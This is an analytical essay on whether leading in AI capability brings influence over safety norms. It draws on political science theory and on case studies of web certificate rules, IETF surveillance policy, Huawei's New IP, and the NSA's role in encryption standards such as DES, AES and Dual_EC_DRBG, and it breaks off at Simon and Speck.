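# Does leading in AI capability buy a voice in global safety norms?

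## What it means to have a voice in safety rules

A safety norm is a shared expectation, standard, promise or law about how people must make a technology safe. Aircraft, medicines and gas stoves all have them, and since 2023 governments and companies have argued over what the norms for artificial intelligence should be. A recurring claim is that only those building the most capable systems of the day, which the industry calls frontier models, can influence the rules. This claim matters because it gives anyone who accepts it a reason to build frontier models, even if they think the models are dangerous.

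The argument that leading in AI capability buys a voice in safety rules has a company version and a country version. In the company version, a developer that cares about safety must keep up with the best models, because officials consult the leading firms and rivals copy them. People often call this having a seat at the table, and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, calls its own version the "race to the top". The country version appears in national strategies. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from January 2025, urged Britain to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and to grow national champions, partly to influence the values, safety and governance of future AI. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, from July of that year, is blunter: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards." The largest ecosystem need not contain the most capable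 model, though, and that difference matters a good deal to whether leading in capability brings influence.

### Leads, gates and the stages of a rule

In an invented example, electric scooters on a group of islands sometimes catch fire while charging. A small firm, Voss, makes a battery that charges in two minutes, and nobody else can work out how. Another firm, Lindqvist, makes a more ordinary battery and sells seven in ten of the batteries used on the islands. The ferry line makes no batteries, but it brings every scooter to the islands and can refuse to carry any of them.

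Voss has a capability lead, meaning it can build something that others cannot yet match. Lindqvist has a market lead, which means a large share of the users or sales, with or without the best product. The ferry line is a gatekeeper, an actor whose refusal shuts others out of something they need. A single company can hold all three positions, but in AI different companies already hold different ones. The most capable models come from American companies. But Qwen and DeepSeek, Chinese models that anyone can download and run, underlie much academic research and industrial use of AI in China and many other countries, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

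Suppose someone wants a rule that every battery must switch itself off when it overheats. Voice is influence over such a rule at any of three stages: the agenda, the text, and compliance by others. The islands' fire brigades put overheating on the agenda by publishing a count of burnt garages. A committee then writes the text. Lindqvist's engineers come to every meeting and get the committee to set the limit at 70 degrees, the temperature at which their battery already switches off. Manufacturers comply because the ferry line will not load a scooter without the switch. Voss makes the best battery in the world but has so far had no influence on the rule at any stage.

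Voss may still have blocking power, the ability to stop a rule or empty it of effect, as distinct from the ability to get one adopted. Its battery runs hot, so it warns the committee that it will leave the islands if the rule passes, and the committee changes "must" to "should, where practicable". The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls such rules "sham standards". The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, replying to him in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), describes them as too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. A count of adopted texts would still record this one as a win for the fire brigades. A safety-minded builder needs the power to get rules adopted, for which blocking power is a poor substitute.

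Taking part in international efforts to govern AI is even weaker evidence of a voice. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations advisory body's count of the most prominent efforts, in which the seven wealthy states of the G7 were party to all of them and more than a hundred states were party to none. The states left out probably had no say in the text, but we can infer much less from participation, because a state can sign what someone else wrote.

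### How a lead could become influence

The simplest route to influence is setting an example. Voss fits a cut-off switch before anyone asks, and other makers do the same because they want Voss's success. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a review of research on how norms spread between states, call this prominence. Norms tend to spread further when the states that hold them look successful and desirable to others. The weakness of this route for a company is that rivals may copy its two-minute charge but not its cut-off switch.

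Expertise also gives people a voice, as does the access to officials that comes with it. A committee that does not understand fast charging has to ask someone who does. In AI, the person with the expertise increasingly works for a company. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, although the machine learning behind them began in publicly funded universities. Technical knowledge also carries formal weight in some places. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains that members of the main international standards bodies can overrule an objection that comes without a technical reason. But knowledge that helps people write a good rule is equally useful for arguing that a rule should be weaker.

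The power to refuse others works differently. Voss could license its battery only to scooter makers who fit the switch, which would make it a gatekeeper for as long as they needed the battery and could not get an equally good one elsewhere. Once Lindqvist catches up, Voss can no longer enforce that condition. The ferry line's power never depended on knowing anything about batteries, and it does not end when Lindqvist catches up.

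Finally, products can become defaults. If most scooters carry a Lindqvist battery, charger makers, repair shops and insurers will all assume a cut-off at 70 degrees, whatever any committee decides. Büthe and Mattli call the result a de facto standard and give Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as examples. The American government is counting on something similar, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* commits it to driving adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards worldwide. This route depends on market share, so a capability lead helps only as far as it wins customers.

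### What political scientists expect

Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), examined how states settled the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from above). States that would all gain from a common rule may still want different ones. On what economists call the Pareto frontier, nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. If Voss wants a cut-off at 90 degrees and Lindqvist wants 70, and both prefer one number to two, no compromise will give both of them what they want. Krasner argued that relative power decides the outcome, and that new technologies shift that power. Of the theories here, his gives the most support to the claim that leading in AI capability brings a voice in safety norms. But where states disagreed about basic principles and one side was far stronger, as in radio broadcasting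 and remote sensing, he found that no common rules formed and the strong did as they liked. A very long lead in AI might likewise leave a country free of common rules without giving it a part in writing any.

Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that a government's power over global rules depends on the size of its home market. Summarising the book in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), he counted the United States and the European Union as the two great powers by this measure and held that agreement between them is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. They agree when changing their existing rules would do little harm to their domestic interests. When they disagree, the world gets rival standards, and technical dominance does not settle the dispute. American pre-eminence in genetically modified crops, for example, did not change European preferences. Smaller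 states can block action in bodies where every state has a seat, such as the United Nations, but Drezner thought this mattered only at the margin, because the great powers can move the issue to another forum. If he is right, a frontier AI company gets the rule it wants only when a government with a large market wants the same one.

*The New Global Rulers*, by Büthe and Mattli, argues that organisation and timing matter more than size in private rule-making bodies. These include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). ISO and IEC committees fix the scope of a standard early and do not reopen settled points unless a later vote rejects the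 draft, so influence goes to those who hear about it first and whose country presents a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body, while the United States has hundreds, which compete and treat information as something to sell. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed managers and technical experts in five industries in the United States and four European countries, and got 1,385 replies. American firms reported more divergence between proposed standards and their own practice than European firms did, 2.42 against 2.06 on a five-point scale. They should have found the proposals familiar if international standards simply followed the practices of the biggest market and the biggest firms. By the last stage at which a firm could still change the text, 83 percent of European firms knew that the standard was coming, compared with fewer than 70 percent of American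 firms. In financial rules, where American institutions were better organised, American interests tended to win. The survey relies on managers' own impressions and covers industries such as steel and rubber, where many firms understand the product. Expertise may count for more when only two or three companies have it.

Rules can also spread without negotiation. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union sets standards worldwide by regulating only its own market. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists the conditions for this: a large home market, regulators able to enforce the rules, a preference for strict rules, and a focus on regulating consumers, who cannot move away, rather than capital, which can. It must also be impractical for firms to keep different standards for different markets. If Lindqvist runs one production line, the strictest island sets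 the standard for all the islands; if it can easily fit the switch to only some batteries, the rule affects only that island. Exporters that have adjusted often then lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on local competitors. When two large markets disagree, Drezner expected rival standards, but Bradford argues that the stricter regulator prevails if her conditions hold. Those conditions do not require the regulator's own companies to be good at making the product.

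In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, norms spread first by persuasion. "Norm entrepreneurs", people with strong ideas about proper conduct and an organisation to work from, win over a first group of states. The tipping point comes once roughly a third of all states have adopted the norm. Others then tend to follow quickly, even without domestic pressure, because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Votes for women took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then reached some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted the norm ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. Leaders still matter in this theory as "critical states", those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. If Lindqvist ignores a battery rule, most of the islands' scooters remain unprotected, so its consent matters even though the fire brigades started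 the push for the rule. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because, as Finnemore and Sikkink conceded, scholars had not explained why tipping happens or how to predict where it will.

### Choosing cases, and what they can prove

People most often test the claim that leaders in a technology gain a voice in its safety rules by looking at internet security, encryption and biotechnology. In these fields, a few companies, agencies or laboratories were plainly ahead while others were still deciding on rules. A good test also needs efforts by non-leaders for comparison. Arms control provides them, because states without the largest arsenals set out to write some of its rules.

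Anyone who compiles such a list can be accused of choosing cases selectively. Chesterman makes this criticism of Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons for AI from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. He finds its starting point, the Second World War, somewhat arbitrary, and notes that it keeps largely to the United States and Britain. Drezner guarded against the criticism by choosing cases that looked bad for his theory, two where globalisation should have been at its strongest and two where activists had claimed victories. That was a sensible precaution, but four cases is still a small sample.

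A few cases can show that a capability lead is not necessary for voice, if a non-leader wrote a rule and the leaders obeyed it, or not sufficient, if a leader pushed for a rule and nobody followed. They can't show how often a lead helps or by how much, because the cases people remember are not a random sample. Historians write about treaties that passed and campaigns that failed publicly. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the temperance movement, which shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery, as a powerful campaign that never reached a tipping point. Less powerful failures have mostly been forgotten. A proposal that was dropped after a leading firm privately objected may leave no record, so the surviving cases probably understate leaders' power to block rules.

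Leaders also often want what would have happened anyway. Krasner found little conflict over the radio spectrum before the 1970s, because states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes bad for all of them. A leading state that proposed a sensible allocation in those years would have got its way and looked powerful. If Voss asks for a cut-off switch that every other maker already plans to fit, its success is not evidence that its battery gave it influence. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which the leader wanted something the others resisted, or wanted no rule while the others pressed for one.

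## Internet security rules and the companies and states that tried to set them

Any website that takes a password or a payment needs a certificate. For years, browser makers wanted a shorter limit on how long certificates last, and most of the organisations that issue them resisted. Both sides voted on it in public, which makes the dispute a better test of influence than most.

A certificate is a small file that ties a website's name to its server's encryption key. Without one, a thief who intercepted a customer's connection to a bank could pose as the bank, and the customer would be sending encrypted messages to the thief. An issuer, called a certificate authority, checks that the applicant controls the website's name and then signs the file. Some issuers are companies, such as DigiCert and GoDaddy, and others are public bodies or non-profits.

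Browser makers decide which certificate issuers to trust. A browser relies on a stored list of approved issuers, called a root store, and accepts a certificate only if its signature traces back to an issuer on the list. Browser makers have good reason to choose carefully. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains that a dishonest issuer on the list can impersonate any website, including sites that never bought anything from it.

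A certificate issuer that a popular browser stops trusting has very little left to sell. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, after what Google described as six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Anyone who uses Chrome to visit a site with an Entrust certificate dated after 11 November 2024 sees a full-page warning instead of the site, even though the certificate encrypts as well as any other. A company can override the block on its own computers, but a shop can't ask its customers to do the same. Google advised site owners to move to another issuer.

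### Four votes on certificate lifetimes

Certificate issuers and browser makers write their shared rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. Formally, issuers can therefore block any proposal.

The case for short lifetimes is that a certificate records only what was true when it was issued. If a company sells its web address, the old owner may still hold a working certificate for it. Under the 2019 rules, an issuer could also rely on a site check up to 825 days old to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so an error could survive for four and a half years. Long lifetimes also delay the retirement of broken cryptography. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), the industry needed five years to eliminate certificates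 using MD5, an obsolete signing method, because some of them were valid for that long. The main objection to short lifetimes is the extra work of replacing certificates more often, which many organisations still did by hand.

In February 2017 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 39 months to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that certificate issuers rejected this by 24 votes to 1. Among the browser makers, Google and Mozilla voted in favour, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained. The single issuer in favour was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose system renews certificates automatically and whose own certificates lasted only 90 days. It was already doing routinely what other issuers said their customers could not manage. This was about as clear a capability lead as the business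 offers, but it persuaded no other issuer to vote for the proposal.

By September 2019 the limit had come down to 825 days, and Sleevi tried again for 398. This time all seven browser-side members voted yes. Among the issuers, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and 2 abstained. The proposal failed because it needed yes votes from 21 of the 31 issuers that didn't abstain.

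Scott Helme, a security researcher, had guessed that the browser makers would make their third attempt somewhere else. In February 2020, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple announced that from 1 September its products would reject any new certificate lasting more than 398 days. Apple's browser, Safari, had about 18 percent of the market, which was enough to make sites comply, because a site normally shows the same certificate to every visitor and few businesses can do without visitors who use iPhones. Helme checked a large sample of the most popular sites and found that a quarter were using certificates that lasted longer than Apple would allow.

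Adriano Santoni of the Italian issuer Aruba, in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), understood Apple to be treating longer-lived certificates as a breach of its root store policy, which would put both the certificate and the issuer's place on Apple's list at risk. The other browser makers followed Apple quickly. Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, adopted the same limit on 22 June, according to *On public TLS certificates lifetime* (2020). Mozilla surveyed every issuer in its programme and found that all already planned to comply by September.

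The Forum adopted the rule only after that. In July 2020 Sleevi proposed a package that wrote the browser makers' existing requirements, including the 398-day limit, into the shared text. It passed with 15 issuers in favour, 4 against and 1 abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, 2020, *Ballot SC031*). Seven issuers that had voted no ten months earlier now voted yes, but this is poor evidence of what they wanted, because a no vote could no longer have kept longer certificates in use. Chris Bailey (2020, *VOTING BEGINS*) explained that Entrust voted no because the Forum had rejected the same limit the previous autumn and its rules were supposed to be best practices adopted by consensus. Even Cisco, which sat on the browser side and supported 398 days, abstained. Its representative, Jos Purvis (2020, *VOTING BEGINS*), worried about the precedent of adopting something that members had turned down.

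In 2025 the issuers gave way on certificate lifetimes. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed reducing the limit in steps to 200, 100 and finally 47 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and 5 abstaining, and all four browser makers voted yes. The issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates since March 2026, according to an update to its notice *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. The limit falls to 47 days in March 2029.

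Ivan Ristić (2025), in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, wrote that issuers "had no choice" in 2020 and put up little resistance five years later. Perhaps automatic renewal had spread far enough to change their minds, and perhaps they also remembered what had happened the last time they said no. The Greek issuer HARICA's response gives some support to the second explanation. In the debate that followed Wilson's *Discussion Period Begins* (2025), HARICA compared the plan to making every citizen renew a passport each year because a few people change their names. It would accept 100 days, since 90-day certificates had worked well for years, but it opposed 47 days and said it could not promise to deliver them for 2028. Two months later it voted for 47. Issuers did not change the number, but they may have won some time, since the adopted schedule puts that step in 2029.

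Apple's influence here came from being a gatekeeper. Anyone able to write a browser could have added the few lines of code needed to reject a certificate because of its dates, but issuers cared about Apple's refusal because it affected hundreds of millions of users. Apple has those users partly because it makes good products, so product quality contributed to its influence indirectly, by increasing sales. Let's Encrypt's technical lead had a slower effect. Its example made short certificate lifetimes look feasible, and HARICA was still citing it in 2025, but it had not been enough to win the votes of 2017 and 2019.

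### A regulator without a browser

States depend on these lists as well. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that supplied the Dutch government, and browser makers moved to stop trusting it. According to one expert, the government had to rely on Microsoft's goodwill to delay the cut-off so that public services could keep running. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025) interviewed that expert and 14 others for *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, a study of the European dispute that followed.

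In 2014 the European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity created the EU's own kind of website certificate. A qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC, names the person or company legally behind a website, and states supervise the issuers that sell it. Few websites bought one. Browser makers, meanwhile, were moving away from displaying owners' identities, and by 2020 the major ones had removed the green bars and company names that marked sites with verified owners, because research suggested that users got little from them.

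In June 2021 the European Commission proposed to make browsers recognise QWACs and show the owner's name. Supporters said this would protect people from fraud. They also had a political aim, and *Response to eIDAS briefing note* (2023), a defence of the plan, described it as part of a push for "digital sovereignty" against domination by foreign technology companies. Critics objected that browsers would have to accept into their root stores every issuer that a member state approved. A government that controlled an issuer could then order a false certificate and read its citizens' traffic, and the browser makers could not simply remove that issuer. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) quotes a warning that automatic acceptance would "replace the security expertise of major browser companies". When a draft leaked in 2023, Mozilla ran a public campaign against it and more than 500 scientists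 signed an open letter.

The European Union adopted the regulation in April 2024, and the Commission seemed at first to have won. Article 45 requires browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, and nobody may add further mandatory requirements. Browser makers may act against a particular certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificate's integrity. They must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor, which can ask them to stop.

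The lawmakers made an important concession in the preamble, which states that the duty to recognise QWACs does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure the web, authenticate domains and encrypt traffic as they think best. A European technical standard published in early 2025 then set out two ways of using a QWAC. In one, the QWAC itself secures the connection, and its issuer must be on the browser's list as well as the state's. In the other, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and the QWAC only supplies the owner's name. Either way, state approval alone does not get an issuer trusted with the connection. The second method, as Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* points out, is much more work for browser makers, but it leaves their control of the root store intact.

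Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, was on the losing side and asked the Commission to add that European issuers did not have to join the browsers' root programmes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which applies from January 2027, cites the technical standard without any such clause and repeats the sentence about browser makers' freedom. Browser makers have meanwhile begun to implement the part of the law that survived. Firefox has supported QWACs since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), and Chromium's *qwac_web_contents_observer.cc* contains code for handling QWACs that arrive separately from the connection certificate.

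The Union set the agenda, wrote the law and secured a label showing the website owner's name, but it did not gain control over whom browsers trust, which was the point in dispute. Dikshit and colleagues judge that the compromise brought limited benefits while still upsetting browser makers and security researchers. They also note that Article 45 could be read as restricting browser makers' requirement that issuers record certificates in public logs, where anyone can spot a false one.

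This result fits poorly with Bradford's theory that the Union can regulate the world through its home market. The market was large, the regulator was willing, and browser makers prefer to ship one product everywhere, yet the Union gave up the most valuable part of its proposal before the law took effect. Browser makers had the power to block it because a browser that trusted the wrong issuer could endanger the citizens the law was meant to protect. But they did not act alone, and it is hard to say how much of the concession was due to the 500 scientists, who had no browser.

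### Rough consensus and the refusal to build in wiretaps

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that uses these certificates, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF writes many of the technical rules that computers use to communicate over the internet, and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. It has no members and holds no formal votes on standards. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, although most work for employers with an interest in the outcome.

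IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), Pete Resnick explained that the chair judges this by asking whether the group has properly answered every objection, not by counting supporters. The group can go ahead despite an objection if it has considered it and found good reasons to do so, but majority support is not enough to override a real flaw, even if only one person raises it. At meetings the chair often asks people to hum for or against an idea, which gives a sense of the room without producing a number that anyone could treat as a result. A company therefore gains a good deal of influence by employing people who can find flaws and write text, but little by filling the room with staff who have nothing to add. Because IETF standards are voluntary, it also helps to own a product in which the standard can be tried out.

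In 1999 engineers working on internet telephone calls asked whether they should build in the features phone companies needed to comply with wiretapping laws, such as the American law of 1994. The IETF debated the question on a special mailing list and then at a packed meeting in Washington. In May 2000 its two leading committees published *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), which said that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. The committees' reasons were practical: laws differed from country to country, and supporting wiretaps would make a protocol more complicated and therefore easier to break into. They expressly took no position on whether wiretapping was right or wrong.

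The policy governed the IETF's standards but had little effect beyond them. Telephone companies still had to obey the law, so equipment makers built interception into their products. Cisco, then the leading maker of internet routers, published its own interception design in 2004. The IETF did not object, and RFC 2804 had encouraged anyone who built such a mechanism to describe it openly.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 led to a stronger statement. At a meeting in Vancouver that November, participants hummed heavily in favour of treating such surveillance as an attack on the internet. Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, and Hannes Tschofenig, who worked for the chip designer Arm, then wrote *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258, 2014). It uses "attack" in a technical sense that ignores motive, so the same defences apply whether the listener is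 a spy agency or a criminal. Designers must be ready to explain how they have taken mass surveillance into account. The American government could monitor the internet more extensively than almost anyone, but that ability gave it no means of blocking the document's adoption.

The change is visible in TLS 1.3, finished in 2018. In older versions, a website could protect every connection with the same long-lived key. Anyone who obtained that key, by theft or by court order, could decrypt all the traffic they had recorded, including traffic from years before. TLS 1.3 dropped this method. The two sides now agree on fresh keys for each connection and then discard them, so a stolen long-term key can't decrypt old recordings. TLS 1.3 also hides the website's certificate from anyone watching the connection. RFC 7258 made the old method much harder to defend, but it was not the only cause of the change.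 Cryptographers had wanted fresh keys for years, and Google had been using them since 2011.

Banks still tried to defend the old method. Many kept copies of their servers' keys so they could inspect traffic inside their own data centres for fraud or faults. In 2016 a representative of the American financial industry asked the working group to keep the method, and the cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied with a flat no. Supporters then proposed optional versions, but a meeting in London in March 2018 ended without consensus. They took the idea to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a variant with long-lived keys for use inside organisations. The banks had money and a real operational problem, but they arrived after the group had settled the main design. Büthe and Mattli found much the same in industrial standards.

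Another group, the makers of firewalls and other inspection devices, changed the text without arguing for anything. When browser makers tested TLS 1.3, a noticeable share of connections failed because these devices didn't recognise the new format. The designers had to make the opening of a TLS 1.3 connection look like that of an older one. The device makers had this effect only because they had sold a lot of equipment that coped badly with change. A large installed base can carry some power to block changes, even if nobody is trying to use it.

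Participation in a body that is open to everyone can still be very unequal. In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted who takes part in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a separate body that sets standards for web pages and browsers. In July 2024, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of the participants in groups restricted to members, staff and invited experts. Google had 693 people across all the groups, three times as many as Microsoft in second place, and the four largest company delegations all came from browser makers. Organisations based in the United States supplied 66 percent of members' representatives, compared with 8 percent for China.

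These figures measure attendance, and each organisation formally has one vote however many people it sends. Xavier and colleagues argue that numbers still help, because a bigger team can coordinate across groups and make a position look widely supported. They also found that the W3C works more like a collection of separate projects than a single enterprise, with most organisations putting the majority of their people into one topic. A smaller organisation can have a real say in accessibility or geographic data while Google and Apple concentrate on browsers and advertising.

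### Huawei's "New IP"

In 2019 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and a leader in 5G mobile networks. That September, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry took a plan called "New IP" to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. IP, the Internet Protocol, is the set of rules for addressing and delivering every packet of data on the internet. The plan's backers argued that IP would not cope with future uses such as holographic calls, remote surgery, and networks that connect satellites to the ground. They wanted the ITU to start work on a replacement with addresses of varying length, guaranteed delivery times and security built into the network.

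Huawei presented this as engineering, but its choice of the ITU was political. The ITU's members are governments, and companies take part without a vote. At the IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, Huawei's engineers would have had to persuade other engineers. Drezner expected powerful states to move a question to whichever forum suited them, as China was doing here.

In March 2020 the IETF responded to Huawei's New IP proposal that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not meet the needs described. It said engineers were already working on several of those needs, and that a second design would duplicate their work and risk splitting the network. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected, as did American and European governments. Some critics feared that identity checks inside the network would make it easier for states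 to cut people off. Huawei denied that this was the purpose, but its public descriptions were too vague to settle the matter. The ITU never adopted New IP, although parts of it were later proposed under other names.

Distrust of China certainly contributed, as the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist four months before the proposal. The ITU's technical committees also prefer to work by consensus, so a determined group of states can stop almost anything. But a friendlier reception would probably not have changed much, because ITU standards are voluntary. Even if the ITU had adopted the new protocol, Huawei would have needed network operators, phone makers, and the companies behind the main operating systems to build it into their products. That meant getting thousands of organisations to replace something that already worked, and unlike Apple, which could simply reject a certificate,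 Huawei had no way to shut out those that refused. The IETF's own successor to the current protocol, IPv6, dates from the 1990s and had the support of nearly everyone who mattered, yet a large part of the internet still runs on the old version.

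## Encryption standards and the loss of trust in the NSA

In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) was so far ahead in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, that hardly anyone outside it could check its work. The agency both reads other countries' messages and protects the American government's own. These jobs conflict, because a strong public encryption standard helps protect the government's messages but makes other countries' messages harder to read. Anyone taking the NSA's advice on encryption has therefore had to wonder which job the advice was meant to serve.

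### A short key and some unexplained tables

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher that government offices and businesses could use for unclassified data. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key should be able to unscramble it. IBM eventually submitted the only serious candidate. It became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, after the NSA evaluated it and helped change it.

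The NSA wanted a short key. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56, which left about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1977 the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try all of them in about a day. The NSA and very few others could afford one. By 1998 computing had become cheap enough for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to build such a machine for less than $250,000 and find a key in 56 hours.

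Critics also worried about the S-boxes, eight small tables that the cipher uses to swap one group of bits for another. IBM and the NSA would not fully explain how they had chosen the entries, which could have hidden a weakness. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. The attack worked well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES, whose tables resisted it far better than random ones would have. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, said in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

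IBM seems to have done most of this strengthening, though a Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had indirectly helped with the tables. DES resisted clever attacks but could be broken with enough computing power, which suited an agency with an enormous computing budget. The NSA's lead gave it real influence over the text of the standard, and banks in many countries then adopted DES, partly because they had few alternatives.

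### A Belgian cipher becomes an American standard

By the 1990s universities and companies had plenty of good cryptographers, and many of them no longer accepted official advice without question. In 1993 the White House promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed by the NSA. The government kept a spare key to every chip, and it was almost the only buyer.

When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it ran an open competition. Entrants could come from any country, but they had to publish their designs, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, and the entrants spent the next two years trying to break one another's work. When Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack at the conference. In 1999 NIST cut the field to five, including three American entries, from IBM, RSA and a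 team led by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. At the last conference, in New York in April 2000, NIST asked attendees for their opinion of each finalist. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 86 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, while IBM's cipher got 13 favourable and 84 unfavourable.

NIST chose Rijndael that October, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The cipher was simple enough to analyse and ran fast on everything from smart cards to large computers. The NSA measured how the finalists would perform in hardware and told NIST that all five were secure enough, but it did not enter the competition itself. In 2003 the government cleared AES for top secret information. ISO adopted the cipher in 2005, and practically every phone and browser now uses it.

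The United States gained influence by running a contest whose result the losers accepted, and the world uses a standard that an American agency commissioned and chose. An American design might have been less accepted abroad, because foreign governments would have wondered what the NSA had done to it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Snowden disclosures

Within a few years the NSA had put much of that goodwill at risk. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a random number generator. A typical generator keeps a secret number, called its state. Each time it runs, it uses the state to calculate an output and a new state. Nobody who sees the output should be able to work out the state.

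Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed, calculates both its output and its next state on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is meant to be practically impossible. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the state is *s*, the output is essentially *s* × Q and the new state is essentially *s* × P. Suppose whoever chose the points started with a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d* × Q. Multiplying the output by *d* then gives *d* × *s* × Q, which equals *s* × P, the new state. That person can read one output and predict every number that follows, including other people's keys. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but that person only has to try 65,536 possibilities to recover them. Nobody else can find *d* from the two points, or even tell whether anyone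 has it.

The NSA supplied both points. ISO approved the generator in November 2005, before NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short conference talk showing that the points could hide a secret number of this kind. They accused nobody, and NIST kept the generator in its standard for years. The generator was much slower than the alternatives, so few people had a good reason to use it, but RSA had made it the default in a popular toolkit for programmers.

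In June 2013 newspapers began publishing internal NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The agency had sought money in budget papers to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", according to a 2017 Reuters investigation carried by iTnews as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. In other documents, the agency counted ISO's approval of Dual_EC_DRBG as a success and described guiding it through four ISO meetings. Reuters also reported that the American government had paid RSA $10 million to include the generator in its toolkit. The NSA does not confirm the authenticity of Snowden's documents and declined to discuss the generator.

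NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013 and later removed it from its standard, and ISO withdrew its endorsement. By then, intruders had already replaced Q with a point of their own in firewalls made by Juniper, an American company, which would have let them read Juniper customers' traffic. The NSA presumably did not intend this use of the generator, which researchers discovered in 2015.

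The NSA had used its expertise to get the text it wanted, and for several years its lead in capability seemed to have given it the influence one would expect. Internet engineers responded to the disclosures with RFC 7258, and in 2014 an outside panel advised NIST to build up its own expertise and rely less on the NSA. By then, the NSA's next proposal was already on its way to ISO.

### Why ISO rejected Simon and Speck

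The NSA began work on two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2011 and published them in June 2013, the same month as the first Snowden stories. Simon suits small chips, and Speck suits software on weak processors, such as those in sensors. In a note on its ISO proposal, the NSA explained that an international standard would help the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

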